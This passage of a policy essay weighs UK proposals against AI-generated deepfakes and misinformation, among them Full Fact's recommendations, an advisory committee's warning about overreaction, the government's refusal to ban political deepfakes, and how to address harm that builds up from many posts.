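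To address deepfakes, Full Fact wants official guidance on whether existing election offences apply to AI-generated content, and an amendment if they don't, with protection for satire and parody. It also wants campaigners who alter a political figure's voice or image to add a marker disclosing the change and naming the promoter, or face civil penalties. These measures are much milder than a ban. The charity argues that legal uncertainty weakens deterrence, and that a correction may not reach the same voters when a deepfake appears in the last days of a campaign.

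Clarifying section 106 would take little effort, and there seems to be no good argument for leaving police to guess what the law means during an election. The marker would help less. A political party would probably comply, because it knows when it has altered a video and has a reputation to protect, but whoever made the Connolly deepfake would almost certainly not have labelled it.

Full Fact's second proposal is a legally binding code for political campaigns, with minimum standards of honesty, accuracy and transparency. The government proposed a code in July 2025 but left it out of the bill. Full Fact argues that voluntary guidance would achieve little, because misleading material can influence voters before anyone corrects it. Full Fact (2026) also cites an Ofcom survey from 2024, in which 60% of people reported seeing false or misleading material about the general election at least once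 in the previous week. Companies have to advertise their products truthfully, but the UK's advertising code has exempted election adverts since 1999.

The study of AI fakes adds little to the case for a code, because a lot of misleading campaign material doesn't involve AI. The misleading local election leaflets that Full Fact found in April 2026 are better evidence, but they also show that a code would be awkward to enforce. A party that uses a national poll to claim a local rival "can't win here" is drawing a bad conclusion from a real number, and a regulator might have to rule on it a few days before people vote.

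The third proposal would require the largest platforms, search engines and AI systems to improve users' media literacy, meaning their ability to judge what they see. Full Fact wants this duty to cover product design, so a platform might have to explain why it has shown someone a video, label AI content and give users more control over recommendations. Ofcom would write a code of practice, and companies would have to prove that their measures worked.

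The charity argues that people lack confidence in spotting fakes, and that companies control the screens on which people see them. It also points to the plan to lower the voting age to 16. In polling that Full Fact submitted to Parliament with the charity Internet Matters, 74% of 13- and 14-year-olds had seen content about news, politics or current affairs online. Among 13- to 17-year-olds who saw political information online, only 53% felt confident they could tell whether it was true.

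This proposal poses the least risk to free expression, since nobody has to delete anything. Its value depends on how companies measure success. People already tend to be too sceptical of accurate news, so a course that makes users doubt everything could raise their score on fake videos and lower it on real ones. Ofcom would need to make companies test users on both.

Full Fact can also point to public support. In its YouGov poll, 66% of adults thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation. That is a good reason for ministers to respond, but the poll doesn't show which of these measures would help.

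### The advisory committee's warning

The Online Information Advisory Committee published its report on 13 October 2026, eight days after Full Fact announced its results. The committee's members serve as individuals, and they, not Ofcom, are responsible for the report's contents.

The Online Information Advisory Committee argues that "disinformation and misinformation" means deceptions and mistakes, so asking what Ofcom is doing about online misinformation is much like asking what it is doing about people making mistakes on the internet. The committee believes any measures strong enough to eliminate false information would also end an open society.

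The committee argues from freedom of expression, which in UK law includes the right to receive ideas as well as to express them, so a platform that deletes a lawful video affects everyone who might have watched it. The committee also thinks people deserve respect for their ability to make up their own minds. It quotes England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, who called the British public "extraordinarily sensible" on almost all such topics. But Whitty has also recommended countering vaccine disinformation "forcefully when necessary", so he evidently doesn't think the public's good sense is always enough.

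The committee accepts that false information can be dangerous, and repeats warnings from the heads of MI6 and the armed forces. But it sees "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting or reacting inappropriately". It therefore wants to protect specific people from specific kinds of harm, such as fraud and foreign interference. Its first formal advice, in November 2025, was about scams. According to MLex's *Online platforms in UK should strengthen fraud measures, advisory body says* (2025), the committee's requests included more detailed data on financial losses, stronger protection for children and teenagers, and closer coordination between regulators.

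In a guest essay for Full Fact's June report, Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS writes that India has shown how badly designed rules on AI content can lead to the removal of legitimate material. If a company risks a large fine for leaving a video up but no penalty for taking it down, it will delete anything doubtful.

But the committee gives no way of comparing this danger with the danger from false information, so "even greater" is a judgement rather than a finding. Its comparison with ordinary mistakes also doesn't fit some AI fakes well. Someone who shares the church bells video may have made a mistake, but the person who typed the instructions for it presumably knew that the woman didn't exist.

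### The refusal to ban deepfakes of politicians

On 30 November 2026, during a Lords debate on the Representation of the People Bill, the government rejected calls from several peers to ban AI deepfake video and audio of politicians and candidates. Mortimer reports that the government refused because there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. The peers had warned that disinformation was reaching more and more voters, and the Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika cited the Connolly and Freeman deepfakes.

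Hazarika's examples answer the government's objection fairly well. Nobody needed detection software to establish that either video was false, because Connolly was still a candidate and Freeman was still a Conservative. A court has to judge only the video in front of it, and it can hear from the person shown, trace the account that posted the clip and examine the defendant's computer. Parliament could also avoid the question of AI altogether by banning realistic recordings that falsely show a candidate saying something, however they were made.

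The objection is much stronger against a rule that makes platforms remove deepfakes within hours. If someone secretly recorded an MP saying something disgraceful, the MP could call the recording a deepfake and demand its removal. With no reliable test for deepfakes, a cautious platform might comply, and voters would lose accurate information just before an election.

The law on sexual deepfakes is a poor model for political videos, although it shows that Parliament is willing to legislate about AI fakes. Sharing an intimate image without consent is illegal whether the image is real or fake, so a platform can remove it without finding out which it is. But a platform has to know whether a political video is real, because the public should be able to see the real ones.

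Full Fact largely shares the government's doubts about technology. Its dataset contains 238 fact-checks of suspected AI-generated or manipulated content, with the number published each year rising from 10 in 2023 to 137 in 2025. Only 66 pieces of content had a visible or invisible watermark. For the rest, its staff relied heavily on human judgement, and they doubt that deepfake detection can work at scale.

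The Electoral Commission is more optimistic. It is developing an AI system to tell candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearing on social media, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. This only partly conflicts with the government's position, because a detector can be accurate enough for warnings but not for a ban. A candidate can ignore a mistaken warning about a real video, whereas a wrongful conviction or deletion does serious damage.

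Canada has accepted the risk in its Strong and Free Elections Act. *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* (Nichols, 2026) reported in June that the Act bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures but exempts parody and satire. The British government could watch how Canadian courts and platforms apply it. British ministers said in March 2026 that they were considering whether to update election offences to cover deepfakes explicitly, and they could still do that if they rejected a general ban.

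### What the study can justify

The 46 items with a substantive potential for harm (41.1%) support action against specific harms. The law can prohibit conduct that usually injures no one. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but drunk driving is illegal because good evidence shows that it makes a crash much more likely. The harm-risk model doesn't yet have comparable evidence to support it. The 41.1% figure is therefore a good reason for police, platforms and regulators to look at certain types of AI fake, but a weak basis for prison sentences.

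Knowing how many of the 46 items were already illegal would also help. If 40 were frauds, threats or false communications, the remedy would be better enforcement, but the argument for new offences would be much stronger if only five were. Lawyers could sort the items in a few days, and the result would be more useful to Parliament than the percentage.

The 66 items with little or no potential for harm (58.9%) are a reason to avoid broad rules. A law that removed every AI fake in the sample would delete about 14 fairly harmless items for every 10 that might hurt someone. The sample wasn't random, so the ratio across the whole internet could be much worse. If only a tenth of AI fakes had any potential for harm, the law would delete nine harmless items for each potentially harmful one. Cunliffe-Jones intended people to use the model this way.

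The advisory committee's approach therefore fits the study's main result best. A ban on deepfakes of politicians fits rather badly because it would miss fake arrests, bogus cures presented by invented doctors, and scenes designed to make Muslims look unreasonable. Unless Parliament wrote the exemptions carefully, the ban would also cover joke videos, such as those of Nigel Farage playing Minecraft.

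But the committee's focus on specific people leaves out much of what worried Full Fact and Westminster, because most of the potential outcomes they recorded could affect society as a whole, often through repetition.

### Harm that builds up

Criminal law is badly suited to effects that build up from many people's acts. Suppose 500 people each post one fake about wind farms, and together the fakes reduce support for a climate policy by one percentage point. On average, each person contributed 0.002 points. No court could fairly convict any of them for that, including whoever posted last.

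The law can add up one person's actions more easily than those of many unconnected people. Harassment, for example, requires a course of conduct, so messages that would be lawful individually can amount to a crime together. A similar rule could apply to someone who runs 50 Facebook pages and posts the same invented story on all of them, but not to 500 strangers acting independently.

Full Fact wants the law to make the largest platforms and search engines responsible for assessing and reducing the risks they pose to civic discourse, elections and public security, with similar duties for widely used AI systems. The EU already has such a law for very large platforms and search engines. Environmental regulators face a comparable problem, and they limit a factory's total emissions without having to prove which day's smoke made a particular person ill.

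A regulator can measure soot in the air and set a limit for it, but nobody knows how many similar videos about migrants would make a riot more likely, or even which videos count as similar. If the category included every misleading claim about immigration, Ofcom would be supervising much of the country's political argument. The advisory committee's warning about overreaction is most persuasive here.

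A narrower duty could cover only how platforms spread and pay for content. For example, platforms could have to stop sharing advertising money with pages that repeatedly post fabricated events, or stop recommending dozens of near-identical AI clips to the same person. Neither measure would remove a post or punish an opinion. Platforms would still need to identify the fabrications, but a page they misjudged would lose some views or income, and its owner could appeal.

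Cumulative effects are also easier to see in an emergency, when dozens of versions of one rumour can spread in a day and a mob may be gathering at a known address. Ofcom proposed in 2025 that platforms have protocols for such crises, and Antoniou (2026) records their introduction in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*. Full Fact welcomed the proposals but considered them too limited, because the Act doesn't require platforms to address wider risks to society.

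An existing law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, could help to provide the missing evidence on slower changes in attitude. It lets ministers require platforms to give independent researchers data for studies of online safety. If ministers used the power well, researchers could find out how often the same people see similar fakes, which they need to know to measure cumulative effects. It would make sense to measure these effects before giving Ofcom a broad duty to reduce cumulative harm, because otherwise neither Ofcom nor the platforms could tell whether the duty was working.
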